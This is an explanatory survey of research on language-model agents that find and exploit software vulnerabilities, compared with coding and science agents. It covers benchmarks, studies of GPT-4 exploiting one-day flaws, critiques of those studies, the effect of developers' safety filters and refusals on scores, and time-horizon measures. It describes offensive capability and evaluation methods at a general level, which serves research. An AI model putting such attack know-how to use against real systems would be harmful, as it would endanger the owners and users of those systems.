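# Language model agents in cybersecurity, compared with software engineering and science

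## What the agents are and what they are asked to do in each field

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A language model agent uses such a model to do work on a computer. The model selects an action, such as running a command, a tool carries it out, and the model receives the result. This cycle repeats until the work ends. Programmers use agents to repair and extend software, and researchers use them on mathematical and scientific problems. Security specialists use them to look for weaknesses in computer systems, and attackers can use the same agents to break in.

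*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) noted that agents could reportedly act as software engineers and help with scientific discovery, but that their abilities in cybersecurity were largely unknown. Experiments since then have filled much of that gap, so researchers can now ask how far skill at software and science carries over to attacking and defending computers. The answer depends a good deal on how each field defines success and on what "carries over" means.

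### The loop, and the program around the model

*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, starts with a request to fix the ValueError in main.py. (The programming language Python reports a ValueError when code receives a value it cannot use.) The program puts the request on a list of messages and sends the list to the model. The model replies with text that includes a command, such as one that displays the contents of main.py. The program extracts the command, runs it in a terminal, adds both the model's text and the command's output to the list, and sends the whole list again. The list now contains the code, so the model can write a command that changes the faulty line, and on the next turn a command that runs main.py to check whether the error is gone. If it isn't, the program adds the new error message to the list, and the model can use it in the next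 attempt. The loop ends when the model writes the command to exit.

As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding program has to resend the entire history each time. This makes long tasks expensive, and eventually the history exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models for the UK AI Security Institute. They had the model replace the older part of the history with a summary whenever the total passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Alternating written reasoning with actions goes back to *ReAct* (2022), and researchers still call a plain loop of this kind a ReAct agent.

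The scaffold, or harness, is everything around the model: the instructions, the tools, the code that runs them, and any memory the program keeps. It can be very small. The agent that Fang and colleagues used against real software in 2024 was 91 lines of code. But the choice of scaffold affects results. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find a flaw in a real program, prove that it existed and repair it, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 5.4% in OpenHands, another scaffold. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to file handling. OpenHands used up the budget sooner because it loaded entire files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines.

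A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out about any test of "an agent". *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and found that some use "agent" for a single model with tools, while others use it for a whole team of planners, executors and critics. Such a team runs several loops of the kind described above, which exchange messages.

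### Software: a bug report, a repository and a set of tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides the standard example of a software task. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives a bug report or feature request, about 195 words long on average, and the project's code as it stood before anyone dealt with the report. The code runs to about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The agent must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. Patches by the projects' own programmers changed only 33 lines on average, so a large part of the job is finding where to make the changes.

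Each patch is checked automatically. It must pass the tests that failed before the programmers' repair and passed after it. Further tests, a median of 51 per task, check that the rest of the program still works. Any patch that passes both sets counts, even if it differs greatly from the programmers' repair. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Anthropic reports that models later went from 40% to more than 80% within a year on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened. Many of the top entries owe their scores partly to elaborate scaffolds, so the SWE-bench team also keeps a separate ranking in which every model runs in the same minimal loop with only a terminal.

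Tests can reject correct work, though. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents perform in a terminal, found tests that required a script at a specific file path the instructions never mentioned.

### Science: proofs, answers and other scientists

Science has no single task of this kind, and its ways of judging range from fully mechanical to barely mechanical. A program called a proof checker can judge a mathematical proof written in a formal language, accepting it only if every step follows from earlier ones. Judging a problem with a definite answer requires a reference answer. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, agents submitted code, which McFadyen and colleagues ran against a reference program for each problem.

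Analysis and interpretation are harder to score. In HealthBench, a medical test in the same study, a second language model gives partial credit using criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Anthropic warns that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive, and advises evaluators to keep comparing such automatic marks with human judgement. Laboratory experiments take even longer to assess, because somebody has to run them and other scientists then have to decide whether the results support the claim.

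### Security: finding, exploiting, repairing, moving through a network

Security work involves more kinds of tasks than software repair and has its own vocabulary. A single example, an imaginary image viewer, is enough to explain most of the terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids | The viewer copies a picture into memory without checking its size, so an oversized picture overwrites other data. |
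| Proof of concept | An input that shows a vulnerability is real, often only by crashing the program | A malformed picture makes the viewer crash. |
| Exploit | An input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain a forbidden effect | A carefully built picture makes the viewer run the sender's commands. |
| One-day vulnerability | A vulnerability already disclosed but not yet patched on the target | The viewer's makers have published a repair, but an office still runs the old version. |
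| Zero-day vulnerability | A vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers | An attacker finds the flaw before the makers learn of it. |
| Capture-the-flag task | A security puzzle whose solution is a secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system | A practice website keeps the flag in an administrator's account that only a break-in can reach. |
| Cyber range | A simulated network on which an agent must complete a whole intrusion | The agent starts on one office computer and must reach a database several machines away. |

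Shi and colleagues describe an agent that did something similar to the image viewer example with a real program. In 23 steps, it traced a memory flaw through the program's image-reading code and built a small malformed file to trigger it.

Agents asked to find flaws usually have to produce a crash as evidence. *CyberGym* (2025) covers 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The agent gets a description of the vulnerability and the code from before the repair, and must write a proof of concept. The evaluators compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to memory accesses and forces a crash when a check fails. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an overview of such tests, the proof of concept counts only if it crashes the old version and runs cleanly on the repaired one, which ties the crash to the specific flaw. The benchmark also has settings in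 which the agent gets no description, like someone hunting for a zero-day, or gets the patch and can work backwards from it, as attackers do with one-days.

An agent that can crash a program may not be able to control it, so evaluators test exploitation separately. They place a flag where only a working exploit can reach it, then compare the string the agent submits with the real one. Capture-the-flag tasks use the same check. For attacks on live web applications, CVE-Bench accepts any of eight outcomes, including an unauthorised administrator login and a changed database, and a program monitors the target for them. Because all these checks test only the outcome, some evaluators also review the record of the run to rule out shortcuts.

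Repair is the security task closest to ordinary software work. Shi and colleagues require that the agent's proof of concept crash the original program but not the patched one, and that the project's existing tests still pass. SWE-bench also imposes the last condition. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee a good repair, since a small share of the patches that passed only added a guard where the crash occurred and left the underlying defect in place.

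On a cyber range, the agent has to chain many such steps. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) lists surveying the network, scanning for vulnerabilities, exploiting them, gaining higher privileges and moving from machine to machine. A range called The Last Ones divides one intrusion into 32 milestones, and McFadyen and colleagues report the share that an agent reaches. This partial credit distinguishes an agent that never found a way in from one that failed at the last machine, when pass-or-fail scoring would give both a zero.

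A crash reveals only some vulnerabilities. Sanitizers catch memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, but they miss faulty logic and most flaws in websites. A high score for "finding vulnerabilities" on a crash-based test therefore shows only that an agent can find one important class of them.

### One attempt or five

The same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so evaluators run each task several times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five does. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

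pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The two figures can differ widely. In the 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 received public descriptions of 15 one-day vulnerabilities and made five attempts at each. Forty per cent of the attempts succeeded, but the pass@5 was 86.7%, or 13 of the 15. If every vulnerability had been equally hard, a 40% success rate per attempt would have given a pass@5 of about 92%. The actual figure was lower because difficulty varied, and GPT-4 failed all five attempts on two of the vulnerabilities.

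Pass@5, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in five attempts, is the more useful measure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed and needs only one success. Pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt, matters more to a programmer who wants to install a patch without checking it. A success within five attempts is also useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. In a capture-the-flag exercise, recovering the flag confirms this immediately, but a scientific conclusion usually can't be confirmed as quickly.

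McFadyen and colleagues also set different token budgets for different tasks: up to 10 million for each attempt at a FrontierMath problem, 50 million for a capture-the-flag task and 100 million for The Last Ones. They found that larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, so 60% in mathematics is not the same achievement as 60% in security. This is one reason researchers also compare tasks by how long they take skilled people.

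### Three things that "transfer" can mean

Transfer generally means that skill gained or shown in one field improves results in another. Studies of agents offer evidence for three different claims about transfer, and separate names help distinguish them.

A *shared lead* means that the same models perform best in several fields. The ranking can change even within security. When Shi and colleagues gave agents a proof of concept and asked only for the repair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 82.3% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 58.5%. When the agents had to find a flaw themselves, GPT-5.2-Codex produced a crash on 30.2% and Opus 4.5 on 24.9%. This reversal is partly due to price, because Opus 4.5 costs more per token and over half of its runs hit a $10 limit. Without the limit, it completed 34.1% of tasks from discovery to repair, up from 19.2%.

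A *shared scaffold* is a program that surrounds the model and works in several fields. McFadyen and colleagues ran one ReAct-style scaffold on software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and used security results that other colleagues had collected separately under a nearly identical procedure. This suggests that the loop is general, but it doesn't show where the model's knowledge of security came from.

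*Training transfer* means that training a model in one field raises its scores in another. It is the strongest of the claims, and the same model leading in both fields does not establish it. A developer with more computing power, more text and better training methods will tend to produce a model that is better at everything. The developer may also have trained the model on security tasks deliberately. Either would put the same model at the top of a programming test and a hacking test, even if training in programming had contributed nothing to its hacking ability.

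To separate these explanations, one would take two copies of a model, train one further on programming alone, and compare both on security tasks with the same scaffold and budget. One would also need to check the programming data for security tasks, because a model trained on enough of them would have had some security training. Some ordinary bug reports concern security flaws, and in the example coding task in Anthropic's guide, the agent must fix a login that lets people in when the password field is empty.

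A low security score also doesn't show that a model gained no security skill from programming practice, because its developer may have trained it to refuse such work. ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning crashes into working exploits, ran its tests under special access programmes to keep safety filters from distorting the results, but still met some refusals.

Developers could substantially limit an agent's hacking skill by leaving security exercises out of its training if the skill comes mostly from deliberate practice on security tasks, but this would not prevent the skill if practice at ordinary programming produces it by itself.

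## Why little was known about agents in cybersecurity

Fang and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that "not much is known" about agents in cybersecurity, but their evidence on agents in software engineering and science was also thin. For software engineering, they cited gpt-engineer, an open program that writes code from a description, and AgentCoder, which uses several agents to write and test code. For science, they cited Boiko and colleagues on autonomous research by language models, and Bran and colleagues, who had connected a model to chemistry tools. All four works date from 2023. The paper also cites SWE-bench as evidence that agents could do complex software engineering, although the best model tested on it had resolved fewer than 2% of the tasks. Software engineering was ahead of security more because it had a public test that anyone could run than because its agents were good.

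In security, Happe and Cito (2023) and Hilario and colleagues (2024) had studied chatbots that advise a human tester, which Fang and colleagues call "human uplift". They class work by Lohn and Jackson (2022) and by Handa and colleagues (2019) as speculation about attack and defence in general. The remaining studies used capture-the-flag exercises or practice websites, and Fang and colleagues had run one of them.

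### Practice websites in February 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) set up isolated websites with 15 vulnerabilities, which they graded from easy to hard. The agent had a browser, a terminal, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web attacks. They told the agent to hack the site but did not name the vulnerability. An attempt succeeded if the agent reached a set goal, such as stealing private user information, within ten minutes.

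GPT-4 succeeded on 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities within five attempts, and in 42.7% of single attempts. GPT-3.5 succeeded on one, and eight models with openly available weights succeeded on none. Without the documents and detailed instructions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13%, roughly the level of GPT-3.5.

### Real software in April 2024

Two months later the same group called those websites "toy" targets and moved to software that people actually use. Fang and colleagues took 14 one-day vulnerabilities from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public list of disclosed flaws, and added ACIDRain, a timing flaw in database-backed shops from a 2017 paper. Attackers had used a form of ACIDRain to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The 15 flaws affected websites, Python packages and software for managing containers (isolated environments for running programs),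 and eight were rated high or critical in severity.

The 91-line agent could browse, search the web, use a terminal, edit files and run code. Its 1,056-token prompt encouraged it to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. The researchers ran ten models in this scaffold on isolated copies of the software and checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

| Experiment | What the agent learned about the flaw beforehand | GPT-4, pass@5 | GPT-4, single attempts | The nine other models, pass@5 |
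|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice websites | Nothing specific | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 42.7% | GPT-3.5: 1 of 15; the rest: 0 |
| Real software, with description | The public CVE description | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 40.0% | 0 |
| Real software, without description | Nothing specific | 1 of 15 (7%) | Not reported | Not tested |

GPT-4 failed to exploit two of the flaws. One was in a web application whose menus relied on JavaScript, where the agent repeatedly tried to use buttons before it had made them available. The other flaw's detailed description was in Chinese, which Fang and colleagues suspect confused the agent because its instructions were in English. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those, so memorised exploits can't explain most of the result.

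Much of what the agent did was ordinary computer use. One successful attack on a WordPress plugin took 100 steps, 70 of which only navigated the site. Fang and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 and the open models seemed much worse at using tools. So a score of zero could mean either that a model lacked security knowledge or that it couldn't operate a browser and a terminal for long enough to apply it.

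Without descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only 7% of the targets, but it identified the right vulnerability more often. In five attempts per target, it identified 33.3% of the vulnerabilities, or five of the 15, and exploited one of those five. (The paper also gives a rate of 55.6% for flaws that became public after the training data ended, which matches five out of nine but no whole number out of 11.) With descriptions, GPT-4 had failed on only two targets, so it must have exploited at least two of the four flaws that it could identify but not exploit without them. The descriptions evidently helped in more ways than by pointing to the right kind of flaw.

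Fang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to planning. The agent tended to choose one type of attack and try variants of it without going back to consider others. It took nearly as many steps without the description (21.3 on average) as with it (24.3). They suspect this was partly because GPT-4 could take in only a limited length of text.

A run cost $3.52 on average, nearly all of it for the 347,000 tokens of web pages and terminal output that the model read. With a 40% success rate, each successful exploit cost $8.80. The paper compares this with $25 for a human expert, an estimate based on half an hour's work at $50 an hour, but nobody timed an expert on these 15 flaws.

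### What the critics disputed

Chris Rohlf, a security specialist, responded to both papers within weeks. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) objected that existing tools such as sqlmap and Burp already find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by brute force, and that the February study did not compare its agent with them. He also pointed to the study's trial on about 50 live websites, which the researchers had picked as likely to be vulnerable and where the agent found one flaw.

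The April study included two conventional scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, and neither found any of the 15 flaws. This only partly answers the objection, because Fang and colleagues couldn't run the scanners on several of the targets, such as the Python packages, which are a kind of software the tools don't handle.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. All were linked from the official database entries, most were only a few lines long, and the agent could search the web. In his view, GPT-4 had found existing attack code and joined the pieces together, which made it an "intelligent scanner and crawler" but did not prove that it could devise exploits. He also thought 15 flaws was a very small sample of the thousands that become public each year, and suspected that choosing flaws that were easy to reproduce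 had made the result misleading.

This explanation fits the fall from 87% to 7% fairly well, since an agent without the CVE description wouldn't know which exploit to look up. The training cutoff rules out exploits recalled from memory, but not those found by search. A run with the descriptions but without web search would have separated the two readings, but the paper doesn't report one. Rohlf tried something similar by hand, giving GPT-4 only a description, and it failed because it lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. But he tested only one flaw, in a chat without an agent's tools or repeated attempts.

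GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two successes involved flaws for which he found none. The nine other models exploited nothing in the same scaffold, which suggests that even finding and adapting a public exploit took some skill in 2024. Attackers can also search the web. The experiment is still decent evidence that an agent could attack some unpatched systems with published flaws, but weak evidence that it could work out the attacks for itself.

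Others doubted how independent the agent had been. A researcher whom Gregory (2024) interviewed for an IBM publication saw language models as "a co-pilot for hacking" that needs human instruction, and wondered whether the study really meant no human intervention. Fang and colleagues seem never to have published a reply to Rohlf. The closest thing to one is a follow-up paper by Zhu and colleagues on teams of agents. In its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, they acknowledge that single agents "still perform poorly" on flaws they have no description of. The follow-up addressed the planning problem by having one agent direct several specialists, but it did not resolve the question about web search.

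### Where the gap came from

One reason so little was known is that real vulnerabilities are hard to reproduce, as Fang and colleagues describe in explaining how they chose their targets. Many CVE entries concern closed-source software, and vendors usually disclose a flaw only after repairing it, so outsiders can't rebuild the vulnerable version. Even with open-source software, the researchers ran into missing dependencies, broken containers and descriptions too vague to work from. Rohlf disagreed with them about nearly everything else but confirmed that rebuilding old code and undocumented configurations is hard. SWE-bench, by contrast, drew most of its material from the public histories of its projects.

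The low scores were probably a second cause. When nine of ten models get zero, an experiment can't rank them or show whether any is improving, and few researchers would expect to learn much by repeating it. But low scores can't be the whole explanation, because SWE-bench also began with scores close to zero and still became the standard test in its field.

Security mostly lacked a common set of tasks like SWE-bench's. That this held research back is again an inference, but the April paper illustrates it well. In it, Fang and colleagues note that Phuong and colleagues had just tested agents on security tasks and obtained substantially worse results. The two groups had used different tasks and agents, and Phuong and colleagues hadn't released the details of theirs, so Fang and colleagues could only guess that the prompt made the difference.

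Fang and colleagues did not publish their prompt because OpenAI had asked them not to, but they offered it on request. In their February study, they withheld both the prompt and the six documents on ethical grounds. These decisions probably limited what other researchers could learn, although the sources do not say so. Removing the prompt and documents had cut GPT-4's score from 73% to 13%, so anyone who rebuilt the agent from the published description lacked the parts that mattered most. Rohlf thought the secrecy was pointless, because defenders need such information and one should assume that attackers already have similar tools.

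Governments had also begun testing, mostly outside the academic literature. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, that it has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023. Some knowledge therefore existed when Fang and colleagues wrote, but their reference list includes none of the institute's work. Private testing may have widened the gap in public knowledge, though this is inferred from the dates and the missing citations.

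The institute's history doesn't really refute the remark, though. Its testing started with "chat-based probing" and only later moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and simulated attacks on networks, so its earliest tests were not of agents. The institute also had little ability to report, since it recalls that the best models of two years earlier, about April 2024, could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

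That is hard to reconcile with a model exploiting 87% of a set of real vulnerabilities in the same month, unless the model succeeded largely because it had the descriptions and web search. In capture-the-flag tasks, the agent generally has to find the weakness as well as exploit it, so GPT-4's 7% is the better comparison. The institute's recollection therefore gives some support to Rohlf's reading, although the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

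### What still gets in the way

Reproducing targets has become easier but is still difficult. For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) assembled 898 real vulnerabilities, about 60 times as many as the April 2024 study. For the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, they started with 403 candidates and kept 185 that they could rebuild and trigger. They used an agent to write some of the missing proofs of concept, so better agents now help to build the tests for agents. The collection leaves out Windows, iOS and Android, but testing agents on closed software is now sometimes possible. Anthropic tried Claude Mythos Preview on 21 patches to the Windows kernel without source code.

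Weak models used to be the main difficulty. In 2026, a researcher is more likely to find that the model is capable of the task but its developer has blocked it from doing it.

Developers train models to refuse such work, and they also place filters around the released product that stop conversations that look dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic switched these filters off for the main tests by Wang and colleagues, as they do for other approved security researchers. In those tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 of the 898 vulnerabilities. With OpenAI's default filters on, 88.2% of GPT-5.5's runs ended before the agent made a tool call. The remaining runs averaged 4.4 valid requests to the model, and none got beyond surveying the target.

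An outsider who tested the public product with the same prompts would have recorded a score of zero, which measures the filter rather than the model. That score shows what the released product will do for an attacker, but not what the model could do if the filter failed or if a customer had special access.

Even with the filters off, Wang and colleagues counted 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1. Other failures are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven targets, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. The drop may reflect poor judgment, less persistence or a lack of skill, and the totals alone don't show which.

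Outside researchers also depend on the developer to get results for the strongest models. Wang and colleagues worked with Anthropic to get their figures for Mythos Preview, the top scorer with 157 exploits. That model had an additional file of instructions, and the paper gives no costs for it. Two agents from rival companies normally judged whether an exploit had used the intended flaw, and people settled disagreements, but Anthropic's Claude Code alone judged the exploits by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

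In an audit of 58 runs from across the benchmark, Claude Code disagreed with human experts twice, both times by accepting an exploit of an unrelated flaw, so any upward bias is probably small. But an independent group can't simply rerun the test to check. The paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although the academic authors designed the benchmark and its methods.

Cost has become an obstacle more recently. The 75 GPT-4 runs with descriptions in April 2024 cost about $260, at $3.52 each. Wang and colleagues estimate an average of $34.55 per task for GPT-5.5, so a single pass through all 898 tasks costs about $31,000. Because of the expense, they gave only a couple of models six hours per task instead of two.

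### "Underexplored" in 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025) still wrote in *DefenderBench* that the potential of agents in cybersecurity "remains underexplored", and contrasted cybersecurity with software development, machine-learning research and web browsing, which had benchmarks of their own. They listed several security benchmarks too, including Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but objected that each covered only one or a few kinds of security work.

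Zhang and colleagues responded with a collection of tasks that range from a simulated network intrusion to spotting phishing messages and answering multiple-choice questions. Only the intrusion requires much agency, with up to 100 steps. The other tasks allow at most five steps, and the extra ones are mainly for correcting an answer in the wrong format, so much of the collection would have suited a chatbot. For code repairs, they score how closely the new code resembles the real repair, without running it.

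By May 2026, the claim that little was known had narrowed to a single step, exploitation. Wang and colleagues call it "underexplored" in a paper that lists 11 earlier security benchmarks, four of which include exploitation and together contain 320 tasks. That description is defensible, but it is much narrower than saying that little is known about the field. Researchers who introduce a new benchmark also have a reason to stress what earlier ones lack, so "underexplored" may overstate the gap in such papers.

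The August 2026 literature review by Nie and colleagues covers 100 papers, of which one is from 2023, about 17 are from 2024, more than 60 are from 2025 and 18 are from the first three months of 2026. These counts are a rough measure of research activity because the review omits work that exists only as preprints, and peer review delays the rest. For example, the review dates PentestGPT, an assistant for human testers, to 2024, but Zhang and colleagues cite it as a work of 2023. There was therefore more early research than the counts suggest, but the growth is far too large for the delay to explain. The type of work has also changed. Most of the research that Fang and colleagues found in 2024 had a chatbot advising a person, whereas in 95% of the papers in the 2026 review the agent can work without routine human intervention.

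So the review gives some support to complaints about the quality of the research, but not to "underexplored" as a description of how much research exists. Nie and colleagues found that methods of assessment often differ too much for comparison. Half of the papers use programs or environments that researchers built for the purpose, while 28% use production systems or realistic versions of them. Only 36% compare the agent with conventional tools, and 9% compare it with the same sort of model without the agent's scaffold. Rohlf had criticised the lack of comparisons with conventional tools in February 2024.

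Comparisons with people are nearly as rare, appearing in 12% of the papers. Nie and colleagues add that these comparisons are hard to standardise, because people differ in expertise and rely on tacit strategies that a benchmark doesn't record.

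## Placing the fields on a common scale

The time a task takes a skilled person is the best available unit for comparing security with other fields, since four hours of skilled work is at least the same amount of time in all of them, although studies of security agents seldom include people for comparison. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, used this idea to build a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

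### From success rates to hours

The mathematics comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. The theory gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals one half when ability matches difficulty and approaches 1 as ability pulls ahead, at a rate that depends on a. METR's researchers put models in place of students and took the logarithm of the human time t as a task's difficulty. A model's ability then also becomes the logarithm of a time, h, and the formula reads

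p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

When t = h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% horizon. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds by 2^β. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators run a model six times on each task and fit the curve to its successes and failures.

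For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (289/27)^β = 4, with both times in minutes. Taking natural logarithms gives

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.58.

With that slope, the model should succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon is one point on a gentle slope, and the model still completes a fair share of much longer tasks. (METR's own comparisons quote slopes per doubling of task length. On that scale Opus 4.5's slope is about 0.4, while the average on METR's suite was roughly 0.6, which would put the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% one.)

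A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

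The estimates are rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and that curve has only two parameters. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has become no worse at anything. At very high success rates, the curve gives implausible results. Opus 4.5's would give a 99% horizon of six or seven seconds, and METR says that a real estimate at that level would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

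The method also requires longer tasks to be harder for the model, which isn't always the case. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded, although price should rise with the hours an engineer needs. When the slope β is close to zero, the horizon becomes unstable. If a model's odds of success rise by half on tasks of every length, its horizon doubles when β is 0.58 but grows more than fiftyfold when β is 0.1.

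An MIT study, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, tested models on about 3,000 text-based workplace tasks. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the task length at which the best models succeeded half the time rose from three or four hours to a week. At a 70% success rate, it rose from one minute to one hour. If a week means 40 working hours, these figures imply success curves with slopes of only about 0.2. The curve for METR's tasks, where the equivalent of the one-week figure is five hours, is very different, so the longer time doesn't show that office work is easier for models than programming.

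### Mathematics and science questions beside software

METR's original work covered software and machine-learning research and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long each task took people. Where the researchers had only a model's overall score, they assumed the average slope from METR's own suite and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

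| Kind of task | 50% horizon of the best models, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, contest mathematics, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its visual interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

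Mathematics and science questions were thus close to software, while using a computer by sight lagged by about two years. Poor tools may explain part of the lag. The paper on OSWorld, one of the tests in that group, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. In 2024, GPT-4 also failed at one of its web attacks because it had trouble with buttons and menus.

Some of the human times were little more than informed guesses. For the contest mathematics, a METR researcher who had taken the exam several times worked out how a student should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. METR warns that any single result is noisy and puts more trust in the pattern across benchmarks.

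The science tasks in this comparison are graduate-level multiple-choice questions from a test called GPQA. They require knowledge and reasoning but no experiments, and METR found that as models neared the maximum score, human time no longer predicted which questions the models missed. The closest thing to research in METR's own suite is a set of machine-learning engineering tasks with automatic scoring. Measuring a horizon for scientific work itself would require whole projects, from choosing a question to defending an answer, and records of how long scientists took on them, including failed attempts. Laboratory work adds another problem, because a cell culture that takes two weeks to grow will take that long no matter who runs the experiment, so elapsed time would be a poor measure of difficulty.

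Records of real research offer a partial substitute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. Horizons at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. But OpenAI's research is largely software work, so his argument bears more on how much benchmarks overstate models' abilities in general than on their abilities in biology or chemistry.

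The nine did not include security. METR listed CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, among benchmarks that still needed human completion times, along with FrontierMath and a test on laboratory protocols.

### Three estimates for security

Sean Peters, a software engineer, had published a time-horizon estimate for offensive security that same month, in a self-funded project he called a rough research note. He assembled 552 tasks, from terminal commands that take an expert a second to a competition problem that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models succeeded half the time on six-minute tasks. METR had reported a horizon of roughly 60 minutes for software, about ten times as long. The offensive security horizon was doubling about every five months.

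Peters suggested that security work might be harder for models because it involves long exploration with little feedback, and because one wrong step can ruin an attack. But he also thought that the human completion times he used could account for much of the gap. Only the 40 tasks from Cybench had times from real competitions, and those came from the first team to solve each problem. He estimated most of the others with help from a language model.

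The limits on the agents probably also mattered. Each model got a single attempt at each task, with at most 25 tool calls for the hardest ones. One of GPT-4's successful attacks in 2024 took 100 steps, so a cap of 25 would have stopped it long before it succeeded.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, released a larger study in 2026. It appears to be the follow-up that Peters had announced with Jack Payne, since it uses his five collections and the two he had planned to add, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which both contain real vulnerabilities. Ten security professionals helped calibrate human times for 291 tasks. With two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours, according to the report, which Clark quotes. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those since 2024.

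The two studies disagree by more than progress can easily explain. About eight months separate the best models in Peters's study from Opus 4.6. At his rate of growth, six minutes would have become about 18 in that time, not 192. Projecting back at the Lyptus rate puts mid-2025 models at around an hour, or somewhat less because the newest models are above the trend line. Peters's method therefore probably produced much of the tenfold gap he found between security and software.

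The third estimate comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI uses self-contained tasks, such as web exploitation and working out what a compiled program does, and reports the horizon at 80% success with 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest.

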